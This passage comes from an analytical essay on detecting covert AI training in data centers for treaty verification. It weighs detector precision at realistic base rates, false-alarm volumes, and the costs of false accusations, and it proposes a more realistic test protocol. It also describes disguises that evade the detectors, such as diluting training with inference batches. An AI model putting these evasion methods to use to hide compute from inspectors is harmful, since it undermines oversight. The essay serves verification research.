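Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The precision is high partly because training made up a little over half of the test data, as their figures imply. If only 1,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips were training, the detector would flag 989 of them, but it would also flag about 3,029 of the other 99,000. Only about 25% of the flags would be right. If 100 chips were training, about 3% of the flags would be right.

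The inspector might still learn something from the total number of flagged chips. A fully honest facility would have about 3,060, compared with about 4,018 at the one with 1,000 chips in training. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large if errors on different chips were independent, but they probably aren't when thousands of chips run the same software. If that software raised the false-positive rate from 3.06% to 4.02%, an honest facility would produce about the same total. The inspector would therefore have to know the facility's normal false-positive rate to well within one percentage point.

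Low false-alarm rates also add up at this scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. The same rate on 100,000 chips would be:

100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 273,000 false alarms a day

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. If alarms are independent random events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7,000 to 1.5 million alarms a day. For the whole facility to average one false alarm a day, each chip could raise only one every 274 years.

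Repeated observation can help a great deal or hardly at all. If the inspector has a 43% chance of detecting a disguised run at each look, ten independent looks give a 1 − 0.57¹⁰, or 99.6%, chance of detecting it at least once. But with a false-positive rate of 3.06% per look, the detector would also flag 27% of compliant chips at least once in ten looks. Acting only on three or more flags out of ten would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.3% and still catch 88% of the disguised runs.

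These figures hold only if the looks are independent. If the disguise always fails on 43% of runs and always works on the others, the inspector would catch the same 43% after ten looks as after one.

The power-meter simulation by Kimpson and colleagues falls in between. Its most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one flag in an hour would be 98%. The study's test caught only 44% of runs in that time, partly because it set a stricter limit on false alarms and partly because some disguises kept working throughout a run.

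### Why the inspector may look too strong or too weak

Several features of the published tests make inspection look easier than it would be. Researchers usually choose the disguises themselves and often fix them in advance. Rahman and Tajdari went further than most by adapting theirs over several rounds, but they used standard AI software, not custom programs that control the chip more directly. They used at most eight chips in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. A state could put far more effort into a disguise and would have a much larger facility to use it in.

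The honest work in these tests is also too simple. Rahman and Tajdari did not include a service handling many users at once, or the data-processing jobs that a real facility runs. Their results still show that honest work can resemble training. Of 286 variations of non-training work on one type of chip, 101 had a ratio of computation to memory traffic within the range measured for training. Their detector handles this overlap by using changes in the readings over time, but a facility with more varied work might run honest jobs that it still mistakes for training.

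Other features of published studies make inspection look harder than it would be. Most studies rely on one kind of sensor, while an inspector could combine several. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and found that some disguises kept the computer's main processor unusually busy. During those disguises, the computer's parts other than the AI chip drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug detected this extra activity, but the AI chip's own sensors could not.

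Rahman and Tajdari's recorded runs were also short, averaging about five chip-minutes, while the runs that matter for a treaty would last weeks. Their hardest case involved adjusting a small set of added weights on one chip, which is very different from building a large new model. They caught disguised training on several chips at least 99.6% of the time, even when they had withheld that kind of disguise from the detector. Although eight chips are far fewer than the thousands in a large training run, this result is more relevant to such a run than the 43% is.

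Detection rates also don't reflect how many extra chips a disguise requires. Suppose an operator runs 20 batches of inference for every batch of training. A training batch takes about three times as much computation as an inference batch, so training would get only 3/23 of the total, or 13%. The run would need nearly eight times as many chips to finish on schedule. That would be ruinous if the inference were useless, but an operator with real customers may need to run it anyway. Rahman and Tajdari expect this kind of dilution to be uneconomic for the largest models, and leave the full cost of the last-round disguises to future work.

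Finally, these studies don't cover what happens after the detector raises an alarm. An inspector could then ask for records, rerun some of the work or visit the site, and might clear up most false alarms without accusing anyone.

### What a false accusation costs

An eavesdropper who misreads a page visit usually loses nothing and can keep watching everyone else, though the consequences can be serious for the person wrongly suspected, especially if the police act on the guess. Even a method with very low precision may be useful to an eavesdropper who only wants leads.

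An inspector who wrongly accuses a state also damages the inspection system. The accused government can dismiss later findings, including correct ones, and may restrict access or leave the treaty. Other members may hesitate to support the next accusation. The harm depends partly on who makes the accusation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, so an accusation would usually come from a rival. The paper argues that findings from a neutral organization are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

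Fear of making accusations can also let cheaters escape. Some treaties allow a state to demand a "challenge" inspection of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have not used this right against suspects protected by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so no government has to accuse another.

An automatic trigger for inspections would need a very low false-alarm rate. By one count, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. A single data center producing 273,000 false alarms a day would produce 3,000 in about 16 minutes. The system would have to combine alarms from many chips and sensors, then resolve most of them with inexpensive checks before sending inspectors.

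How certain the inspector needs to be depends on what they would do next. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the inspector should be at least 90% sure before accusing. Being 10% sure is enough to request records if a needless request does only a ninth as much harm as a useful one does good.

Suppose an alarm about a facility is right 25% of the time. That easily justifies asking for records, but an accusation requires 90% confidence that the facility is cheating. The odds of cheating would have to rise from 1:3 to 9:1, so inspectors must find something in the records that is 27 times as likely at a cheating facility as at an honest one.

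### A test that would mislead less

The method Shadbeh and colleagues used on Tor could be adapted for data centers. Cooperating operators would record network traffic and power use at working facilities for several months, including busy periods, equipment failures and software updates. Researchers would then run known training jobs on some of the same chips, both openly and in disguise. Unlike the Tor researchers, they could use the operator's job records to help explain any alarm in the background data.

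Other teams should be able to use the recordings. Jansen, Wails and Johnson surveyed 28 collections of Tor traffic and found that researchers had made almost all of them with automated browsers, without realistic base rates. To protect users in their own collection, Jansen and colleagues recorded only a random sample of connections over 13 weeks, replaced each domain name with a hash that used a secret value, and later destroyed that value. Operators could protect customers similarly, since a detector needs the size and timing of traffic but not its content.

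Researchers would need about 300,000 chip-days of background recordings without a false alarm, such as 10,000 chips for a month, to show with 95% confidence that 100,000 chips would produce no more than one false alarm a day. Kimpson's 8.8 hours are about a third of one chip-day. If inspectors judged groups of chips together, researchers could use less data, but they would still need recordings from many different facilities and types of honest work.

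Researchers should train the detector on some facilities and test it on others, using later recordings and unfamiliar families of disguise. A separate team should design those disguises with a copy of the current detector, not the previous version. The researchers should score the detector, retrain it on the recordings, and score it again. The first score would show whether an inspector could catch a run in progress, and the second would show whether the inspector could discover the run later from stored data.

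The researchers should report the detection rate for the most successful disguise, and count whole training runs instead of short windows. They should also report how detection improves over days and weeks, and how much extra computing the cheater needs to produce an equally good model. They should give false alarms per facility per day and calculate precision for several base rates.

The test should continue after an alarm. Inspectors could be limited to, for example, 20 requests for records a week and one site visit a month. At the end they would decide whether to accuse each facility, without being told which ones had hidden training. The researchers could then measure how often the whole procedure leads inspectors to accuse an honest operator and how often it lets a hidden run finish.
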